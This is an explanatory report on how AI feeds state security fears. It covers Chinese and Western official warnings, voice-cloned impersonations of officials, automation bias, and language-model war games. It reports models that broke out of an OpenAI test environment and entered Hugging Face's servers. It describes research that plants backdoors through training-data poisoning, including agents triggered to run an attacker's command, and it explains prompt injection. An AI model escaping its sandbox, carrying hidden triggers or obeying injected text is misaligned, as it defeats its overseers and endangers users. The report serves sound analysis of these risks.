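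The ministry gave its most specific warning in June 2026, in a notice about "AI relay stations". These are paid intermediaries that pass a user's question to a Chinese or foreign model and return the answer. Relays are often cheaper than the official services, accept Chinese payment methods, and let users get around restrictions on foreign models. South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) described a thriving grey market that exists because neither Anthropic's Claude nor OpenAI's GPT models are officially available in mainland China.

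China's Ministry of State Security (2026) listed four dangers of relays. Some keep users' data and sell it to other AI companies for training. Some pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, and its poor answers can mislead users when they make decisions. Others hide backdoors that criminals use to steal passwords or take control of a computer. Some send data to foreign servers without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose personal, commercial or state secrets.

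The ministry named no relay, victim or foreign agency, and gave no figures. But all four claims describe things relays can technically do, and a company could test for some of them, for instance by comparing a relay's answers with those of the official model. Most of the misconduct the notice describes is ordinary fraud by relay operators, which makes the notice hard to dismiss as anti-foreign propaganda. It does serve the state's wish to control what people use, because it discourages a way around official restrictions.

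The ministry has been vaguer about infrastructure. It warned in its "hidden weapon" article that malicious users of AI could undermine critical infrastructure. Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen Yixin, the minister, feared dire effects on transport, energy, finance and communications, and warned of "AI-driven cognitive warfare", meaning the manipulation of what a population believes. Chen considered online rumours the most prevalent hazard.

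### The Qiushi essay

The strongest Chinese warning about AI appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, under the name Qing Yuan. It carries political authority, but it isn't an intelligence assessment, and nothing in it indicates that the Ministry of State Security supplied or checked its claims.

Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that forged audio of politicians had crossed borders in 2026 and stirred up opinion in several countries, and that criminals had used AI to automate attacks on water and power systems in several cities. Qing Yuan also wrote that military command systems were shortening the time for decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. According to the paper, frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints,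 and during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

Qing named no politician, city, weapon or model. The claim about water and power is the most serious one that outsiders could check, but Qing gave no place or date to look up and did not say whether the attackers had interrupted any supply.

The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers Qing's essay the strongest language about existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean, more loosely, a burst of progress, some may treat the essay as the journal's own opinion, and Qing did not call for development to slow down.

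Qing devoted much of the essay to blaming "individual countries", which must chiefly mean the United States, for restricting exports, forming exclusive clubs and treating AI too readily as a security matter. Qing said this had damaged trust and blocked cooperation on military AI. Eleven days later, Qiushi's website published an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which kept the dangers Qing described but left out these accusations.

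### What rivals agree on

The table compares the Chinese texts with McCallum's speeches and the American assessments.

| Danger | American and British officials | Chinese ministry and *Qiushi* | Whom they blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or false information | Russian deepfakes; manipulated elections | Forged audio of politicians; AI-made disinformation | Americans name Russia and China; Chinese texts name criminals or leave the culprit vague |
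| AI-assisted attacks on vital services | Extortion of health and emergency services | Attacks on water and power in several cities | Mostly unnamed criminals |
| Faster decisions in war | AI that influences targeting | Less time for command decisions | No country |
| Systems that escape control | A future risk for McCallum; possible in Gabbard's written statement | Signs already visible, according to Qing | No enemy, though Chinese writers fault US policy |
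| State surveillance and censorship | Chinese surveillance, in the 2024 and 2025 assessments | Absent from the June notice and Qing's essay | Americans name China |

The two sides agree most about dangers that can't be blamed on a particular enemy. Both worry about machines escaping control and commanders having too little time. After the two presidents met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

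When officials name an enemy, they name a rival country. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that McCallum, the head of MI5, called Russia "aggressor number one" in October 2026, and that Russia and Iran deny hostile acts in Britain. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a lecture in which the head of Britain's cyber security centre said his staff had handled more than 200 incidents affecting national infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. Those figures cover cyber incidents in general, so they don't show how many involved AI.

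Repression is the clearest case of a danger that only one side describes. China says nothing about its own surveillance, so the American claim lacks Chinese corroboration and has to be judged on the evidence for it. China's silence isn't evidence that the claim is false, because a government has little reason to list its own policing as a threat.

Agreement between rivals weakens the charge that one of them invented a danger to harm the other. A Chinese party journal would be unlikely to repeat fears of uncontrollable AI if they were only an American excuse for holding China back. But security services on both sides can benefit from the same fear, which gives them another motive to exaggerate. MI5 has gained a new centre, and the Chinese ministry's warnings support tighter control of what citizens read and use.

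The agreement is also stronger evidence if the two sides reached their views separately. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and that a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. One warning raises the probability from 50 to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. If the second warning relies only on the first one's sources, the probability stays at 75%. When two governments rely on the same public reports, the second government's warning therefore adds little evidence.

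Chinese and Western concerns appear to overlap. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that warnings from researchers at the American company Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where officials were already preparing for some of the same risks. In July 2026, Qiushi's website published a commentary that relied openly on American and other Western sources, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong Yan, 2026). It quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and included the sceptic Yann LeCun's reply that people project their own behaviour onto machines.

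Zhong's main evidence was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed. The company was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety limits but barred them from direct access to the internet. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong blamed American policy for putting too little weight on safety, and cited no comparable failure by a Chinese model.

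This incident is probably one of the "signs" Qing meant four months later, though Qing did not cite it. It is better evidence than either government's warnings, because OpenAI was admitting something that damaged its reputation. It shows that models can break through a barrier while pursuing a task people gave them. McCallum's fear of an actor able to out-think people and Qing's fear of a threat to human survival go well beyond what the incident shows.

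## False information fed to officials and to AI systems

A government can follow its procedures carefully and still make bad decisions if its information is false. Impostors have used AI to copy the voices of senior American officials, and researchers have planted hidden behaviour in language models by adding a little text to their training data. But there is no documented case of a government changing a policy or a military order because of an AI forgery. The main official guidance on AI in power and water systems doesn't cite any real failures.

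Someone who hears a forged voice may know the speaker, find the request odd and phone back, but a program will act on a false sensor reading that falls within the range it accepts unless an engineer has built in a check. A forged document can also deceive both an AI assistant and the official who uses it. The official may read only the assistant's summary and never see the misspelt name or wrong letterhead that would have revealed the forgery.

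### How a forgery reaches a decision

Forged information usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it. Suppose a minister's aide receives a voice message, apparently from an ally's defence chief, saying that the ally will withdraw its ships tonight. The aide writes a note of the message, and a colleague copies it into a briefing. The minister then reads that "the ally has told us" about the withdrawal. The briefing leaves out the best clues to the forgery, which were the unfamiliar phone number and the slightly flat voice. A forged photograph or document can reach the minister in the same way.

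Time pressure makes this worse, because the delay from checking a message can itself do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a message is fake, and that acting on a fake would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from acting at once is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units. If a phone call would reliably expose a fake and the delay would do only 5 units of harm, the official should make the call. In a crisis, the same delay might do 50 units of harm, so acting without checking would be reasonable, which is why forgers try to create urgency.

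They also show the value of a second channel, such as a secure line or an embassy officer who can walk over and ask. A second channel makes checking quicker, so officials can do it even in a hurry. A forger therefore gains by moving the conversation somewhere the target has no other way to reach the person being impersonated.

### Impersonations of senior officials

Impostors posing as American officials have fed false information to real officials. The FBI first warned about them in May 2025, saying that since April they had sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to targets including many current and former senior officials. The FBI's December 2025 update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, dates the activity back to 2023 and lists White House staff, Cabinet-level officials and members of Congress among those impersonated.

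According to the update, an impostor opens with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. There the impostor may ask about trade and security negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or mention a seat on a company's board. Some have asked for money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to somebody else. Others have asked for an authentication code that gives them the target's contact list, which they can use to find new targets and believable reasons to write to them.

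Most of these requests would be as useful to a thief as to a spy. The questions about negotiations come closest to what a foreign government would want to know, but the FBI did not identify the impostors or say how many people complied.

The best-documented case involved Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes a cable in which the department said someone had created a Signal account in mid-June 2025 with a display name that looked like Rubio's official email address. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

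*State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) cites an official who said the impersonation attempts failed and called them "not very sophisticated". The official spoke anonymously and had some reason to play the episode down. The department saw no direct cyber threat to itself but warned that information shared with an outsider could leak if the impostor compromised the outsider's account.

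Lee also described an earlier case of someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from Wiles's personal phone. The calls did not come from Wiles's number, but some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated. Knowing whom to call may have helped the impostor as much as the voice did.

Fraudsters seeking money have had more success. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake version of Singapore's prime minister that appeared on a Zoom call and helped cheat a man out of US$3.8 million. The case shows that asking for a video call, once a sensible way to check a suspicious voice, is no longer enough.

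In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, members of his family and a bodyguard. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reported that they were suspected of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency. The security ministry said the scheme had extorted "substantial amounts of money". If the charges are true, this is the clearest of these cases in which a forgery worked on officials, though the reported harm was financial and did not involve a court ruling or a policy.

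Forged wartime footage tends to reach the public before it reaches officials. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Fabricated footage spread again during the Iran war of 2026. Commanders can check a claim about lost aircraft against radar and their pilots' reports. A fake could still affect leaders indirectly by angering voters, but there is no publicly confirmed case from either war of a fake changing an order.

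### Fooling the experts

In 2024, ODNI stated that Russia was "developing the capability to fool experts", which implies that Russia did not yet have it. ODNI did not say how likely Russia was to succeed, or by when. "Experts" could mean forensic examiners, who look for traces in a file, or regional specialists, who know how a particular general talks, and a fake that deceives one group may not deceive the other.

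Elsewhere in the same assessment, ODNI wrote more cautiously that Russia's influence actors "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences, although it had stated as fact that Russia was already making deepfakes. Both statements can be true if Russia was aiming its deepfakes mainly at other audiences, such as people in war zones. But without a published example, outsiders have little reason to treat the claim about experts as more than a plausible warning.

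Agencies' advice to potential targets relies partly on spotting flaws in fake audio and images. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) tells people to listen for a flat tone or choppy sentences. The FBI suggests looking for distorted hands and inaccurate shadows, but says a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. These flaws will become rarer as the software improves.

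Both agencies also recommend confirming a message through another channel, and this advice should last longer. A target who finds the official's number independently and calls it doesn't need to judge the quality of the forgery. The method fails only if the attacker also controls the real phone or account, or if the official can't be reached in time.

### How attackers mislead an AI system

An attacker can mislead an AI system by tampering with the data it learns from or the data it reads later. Tampering with the training data, known as data poisoning, can build a fault into the system that is present wherever people use it. Removing the fault may mean retraining the system from the beginning.

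An attacker can alter the information an AI system works from, such as a price, a photograph or a meter reading, without changing the system itself. Clapper's 2016 example of automated trading involved this kind of weakness. The damage may be limited to one decision, and the attacker has to reach the data each time.

Hidden instructions, the method in the FBI's December alert, work because language models receive the user's instructions and the documents they process as one stream of text. If a user asks a model to summarise a report that contains an instruction to leave out a certain fact, the model may omit that fact. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

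### How little poison is enough

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text to poison a model, so larger collections would offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns).

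The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. In this case, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Within this range, an attacker would therefore not need more poisoned documents for a larger model. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

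The figure of 250 may not hold for all models and behaviours, since the largest models in use are much bigger than 13 billion parameters and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes later experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison varied with its size and how far its training had progressed. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor would survive the additional training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

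An attacker also has to get the poisoned text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether attackers could do this through comments on ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a public archive of the web and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in their own copies with planted text and ran the pages through the tools that developers use to prepare training data. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters.

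Multiplying the three figures gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker would therefore have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Software can post that many comments. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers did not post on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some of the text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the praised company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean instruction-following data, the difference fell to less than three percentage points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

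Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and poisoned the early training so that a trigger would make an agent run an attacker's command. Later training on clean data did not remove the behaviour. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts with the smallest model and 92.7% with the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. Standard tests of ability showed no sign of the fault, so they would not have alerted a buyer.

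The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the model's 32 attempts produced a success. An attack with only an 8% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 93% of the time. With a rarer trigger that the attacker had to plant, the success rate for the largest model was 10.5%, even with 32 attempts.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Amount of poison | Planted behaviour | After later clean training |
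|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents sufficed | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested for the training that makes an assistant |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001 to 0.1% of training text | Preference for one company | Mostly gone in the larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | 600 million to 4 billion | 0.0005 to 0.1% of training text | Running an attacker's command after a trigger | Survived, more often in larger models |

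The results may conflict because the experiments tested different behaviours. A general preference can affect many ordinary answers, so later training has many chances to change it. A backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, and clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so later training has little chance to correct the hidden behaviour. The experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has yet run both attacks under the same conditions.

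For governments, false claims may be harder to filter out than gibberish. Some developers have another AI model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. This makes the Chinese ministry's warnings about polluted data technically credible. In all three experiments, however, researchers poisoned their own models, so the results do not show that any state has done this to a model that officials use.

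### AI in power and water systems

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries said that plants mostly use small predictive models near the machinery, for example to notice that a motor is about to fail. A model that monitors a pump does not learn from comments on websites. Plants typically use language models in the business offices, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

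The experiments with web text therefore apply mainly to the office systems. To poison a predictive model, an attacker would normally need access to the operator's records. Suppose a water company trains a model on a year of pressure readings. An intruder who altered enough of those readings could train the model to treat the pressure drop caused by a leak as normal. If the intruder could change only the live readings, they might hide one leak for one day. In an office system, a hidden instruction in a maintenance report might lead an AI assistant to recommend the wrong repair.

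CISA and its partners warned about manipulated data and prompt injection, but many of their reasons for caution involve no attacker. A model can drift, or become less accurate, when new equipment in a plant produces readings unlike the ones it learned from. Language models can also invent plausible answers, and an operator who acts on one could damage equipment or stop production. Staff who rely too much on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which they will need if the AI fails.

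False alarms are another concern, and the agencies advised operators to compare how often they occur with how often real faults do. Suppose a plant has one real fault in every 1,000 hourly checks. Even a model that catches 99% of faults and wrongly raises an alarm in only 1% of normal hours will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. Operators who see that many false alarms may well ignore a real one.

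The agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They used "almost certainly" to show the strength of their recommendation, not to give a range of probability.

Their advice is to understand AI, decide whether a plant needs it, set up rules and testing for it, and keep humans in charge with a safe fallback. An operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. Engineers should test the AI away from live equipment and send data out of the plant's network instead of giving the AI permanent access to it. A person should approve important actions. If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

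Much of this advice would help whether the false information came from an attacker, a broken sensor or the model itself. The agencies suggested, for instance, that staff check an AI's output against a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or by looking and listening themselves. This gives staff a second channel of information, so an attacker who has falsified one instrument would have to falsify the other as well.

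Human approval is a limited safeguard. The agencies said that operators may misread an AI's output, and that it is still unclear whether tools for explaining a model's reasoning are good enough for industrial plants. A person who can't tell why a model recommends closing a valve can only trust the recommendation or reject it. People also tend to trust automated systems too readily, which is known as automation bias.

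The agencies cited no real case in which AI had failed in a power station, a waterworks or any other plant, and didn't say whether they knew of cases they could not publish. Their one worked example, an AI system that predicts when a generator will need repair, is fictional. The risk they listed for it is that staff might replace equipment too early, which would waste money but be far less serious than a blackout. Cisco, Darktrace and other companies that contributed to the guidance sell security products, so they have an interest in the subject, but the advice to consider not buying AI at all doesn't seem meant to sell products.

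The guidance is good engineering advice based on known weaknesses of AI and industrial systems. It doesn't show that such failures are common, and even one real incident would have made it more persuasive. The precautions are still worth taking where an error could contaminate water or cut off electricity, because waiting for an accident to reveal the danger would be too risky.

### The objection that forgery is old

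Sceptics can reasonably reply that governments have always had to deal with forged letters and false reports. Clapper's 2015 warning about altered information did not depend on AI, and the fake Rubio apparently fooled nobody. If officials usually expose fakes quickly, AI may have increased the number of attempts without causing much more harm.

How quickly a warning must arrive depends on the decision. The State Department sent its worldwide warning on 3 July 2025, more than two weeks after the fake Rubio account appeared. That was soon enough to protect most diplomats from a slow attempt to win their trust, but it would have been too late for a minister who had to respond to a reported attack within an hour. The wider campaign began in 2023, and the FBI first warned the public about it in 2025.

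The known cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears mainly about fakes that somebody has exposed. A successful forgery might still be in a government's files, accepted as a genuine report. That is a reason to be cautious about claiming that fakes always fail, but it isn't evidence that many have succeeded.

The sceptics also overlook the risk that people will stop believing true evidence. Once people know that software can forge a voice, a leader caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, even if nobody has made a forgery. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

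Easy forgery can make even a genuine recording much weaker evidence. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a general has ordered an attack, and then hears a recording of the order. If such a recording is 50 times as likely to exist when the order is real as when it isn't, the probability rises to 98%. If forgery has become so easy that the recording is only twice as likely to exist when the order is real, the probability rises to just 67%, and the analyst has much less reason to warn anyone.

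The FBI now tells people not to assume that a message that appears to come from a senior US official is authentic. The advice is sensible, but it also means that a foreign minister should hesitate over an urgent message that really is from the Secretary of State. The harm from such doubt is hard to measure, since a government that ignores a true warning may never learn that it was true, or may blame the consequences on something else.

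A second channel also helps here, because an ally can call back to confirm a real message as easily as to expose a false one. It doesn't work for a recording from an anonymous source inside a hostile government, because nobody can safely call the source. Analysts then have to look for other evidence, such as troop movements or intercepted orders, and they may not find it before the decision is due.

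## Speed and over-reliance when AI advises on war and crisis

A government can also make a bad decision with genuine information, such as a satellite image or an intercepted call. If an AI system analyses the information in seconds, officials may decide sooner than they need to, or accept the system's conclusion without enough checking. Haste and over-reliance can occur separately. A general may trust a bad recommendation even with a whole day to think, and an enemy's faster machines may leave only minutes to decide, even for a general who distrusts every machine.

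Experiments and accidents suggest that people sometimes rely too heavily on automated advice. After an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, officials reportedly blamed over-reliance on AI and several other failures. The evidence that AI leads rival governments to push each other to act faster is much weaker and comes mostly from theory.

### The argument step by step

The worry about speed combines four claims:

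1. AI lets armed forces and intelligence agencies analyse information much faster.
2. Their rivals then feel that they have to decide just as fast.
3. People in a hurry, or people used to a system that is usually right, check its output less.
4. Some errors therefore lead to action before anyone notices them.

Faster analysis is the best supported of these. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites an American estimate that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* credits an AI-enabled system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But faster analysis doesn't have to shorten deliberation, because officials can use the time saved to debate the reports.

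They lose those nine hours only if something forces them to act, and the pressure usually cited is a rival. Suppose two countries would each like a day to consider an alarm, but each fears that the other will destroy its missiles on the ground. If one learns to decide in an hour, the other can no longer safely take a day. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, has argued that speeding up decisions in this way could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear powers from war, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

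The logic is sound, but nobody has published a case of a government deciding earlier because its rival had AI. ODNI's statement that China's military wants to process information at "machine speed" describes an ambition. The pressure to decide quickly depends on weapons as much as on software. A country with missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find has less reason to hurry, because it can absorb an attack and still retaliate. Countries with vulnerable missiles faced this pressure long before AI.

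Over-reliance on AI can do harm even when neither side is racing to act faster than the other. A commander who chooses to attack a much weaker enemy can still approve a bad target because the software suggested it. Mistakes do more damage when they cannot be undone, so a missile strike on the wrong target is worse than a wrong sentence in a briefing, which an analyst can correct the next morning.

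### What an alarm is worth

False alarms are a bigger problem in missile warning than in fault detection at industrial plants, because attacks are much rarer than faults. Suppose an AI system that watches for missile attacks detects 99% of real ones and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Suppose also that a real attack occurs in 1 of every 100,000 checks. In ten million checks, the results would be roughly as follows.

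| | Real attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms are right, or about 1%. But an official who hears that the system "catches 99% of attacks" may easily conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be right.

The example assumes that attacks are far more frequent than they are in peacetime. A system that made one check a minute would complete 100,000 checks in about ten weeks, so the numbers imply an attack every ten weeks. A peacetime alarm is therefore even less likely to be right than the example suggests, while an alarm in a severe crisis might be much more likely to be right. If officials already had good reason to think that 1 check in 100 would coincide with an attack, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. How much to trust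 the alarm therefore depends on a judgement about the political situation that the sensor doesn't supply.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still a useful reason to look again, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack almost a thousandfold. If a second system with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 91%, provided the two systems did not share a source of error, such as the same satellite. But a separate check takes time, and an official who feels too rushed to wait for it is acting on a 1% chance that the attack is real.

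### When people follow a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with some or all of its features obscured.

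In most rounds, the participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in training, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in 20% of cases after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People with a moderate background therefore seem to trust AI most. People who had done well in practice also relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

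These percentages include cases where the AI agreed with a person's first answer. There were only two possible answers, so advice that was right or wrong at random would have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If few people abandoned an answer that the AI supported, a switching rate of 25% means that people switched about half the time when the AI contradicted them.

Some people who switched replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The switching rates count good and bad changes together, so they don't measure automation bias directly. In this experiment, a well-trained human analyst also persuaded people more often than a well-tested AI did, so AI did not always worsen the old problem of deferring to confident advice.

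Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the military staff who identify aircraft, since those staff are fairly junior and there is no obvious reason they would respond differently. The results are weaker evidence of how a president or a defence minister would respond. The participants also risked nothing by being wrong.

Real operators have made similar mistakes. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and its means of recognising friendly aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In an organisation with that practice, operators trust the machine by default and have to make an effort to doubt it.

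Senior British officials behaved quite differently in an exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran in January 2024. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, had commissioned the research. Thirty people, mostly analysts and other government staff, took part in interviews and focus groups, and 16 senior officials worked through an invented threat to an election. The officials received assessments that relied partly on the output of an imaginary AI classifier.

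The officials examined this material much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause, and they would use its findings to start an investigation but not as the only basis for drastic action. One official admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident about deciding anything. Too much distrust can also do harm, because it can stop a government from acting on a correct warning.

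The exercise was small, and people who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual. The officials also had a technical expert in the room and didn't have to answer within seven seconds. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less reassurance as AI becomes familiar. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to follow it, so officials who were wary in 2024 could have become too trusting since. That is only a guess, because their survey compared different people at one time and didn't track the same people as they learned.

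### Language models in war games

Researchers have also tested what AI recommends in a crisis, mostly by having language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment. Eight AI agents, all running the same model, each led a country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times, and measured escalation by giving more points to more violent actions.

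No model significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days in any scenario, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. Some runs turned violent suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict. Among the models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose them in about 0.2% of actions or less. A version of GPT-4 without safety training once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack, and it chose such attacks about 7% of the time.

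Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. All five models are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The large effect of safety training is more useful, because it suggests that escalation is not a fixed property of language models.

That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts to play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had language models simulate similar teams. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Simulated teams of pacifists also did not behave significantly differently from simulated teams of "aggressive sociopaths". A staff college that used such a model to rehearse against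 a cautious enemy and then a reckless one might therefore see little difference between the two.

Payne's own games used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

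At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation, which a random accident built into the game raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly.

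The finding most relevant to the argument about speed is that GPT-5.2 escalated more often when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of its matches. A government that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it harmless.

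The deadlines in Payne's games made a loss final and meant that the opponent would soon have no chance to retaliate, but the models had no less opportunity to reason on the last turn than on the first. The scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of time. The games show how a model reacts to a description of urgency, but they don't measure the errors that people or machines make when they have less time to think.

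### What a game can show about a government

The rules of Payne's games favoured escalation. Each turn, the side with the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the difference between the moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory. Payne also told the models that one leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Real leaders who use a nuclear weapon have to face the deaths, the fallout and their allies' reaction, and gaining territory would hardly make up for that.

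Payne reasonably replies that if the set-up had dictated the result, all three models would have behaved alike, and they did not. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. The rules may still well be why the models used nuclear weapons in so many of the games, even though they can't explain the differences between models.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, noted that experiments of this kind had produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players and argued that nobody yet knows why the escalation occurs. Rivera and colleagues suspected the training data, because scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how crises calm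 down. Language could matter too. All of Payne's games were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether cultural associations in other languages make models more restrained.

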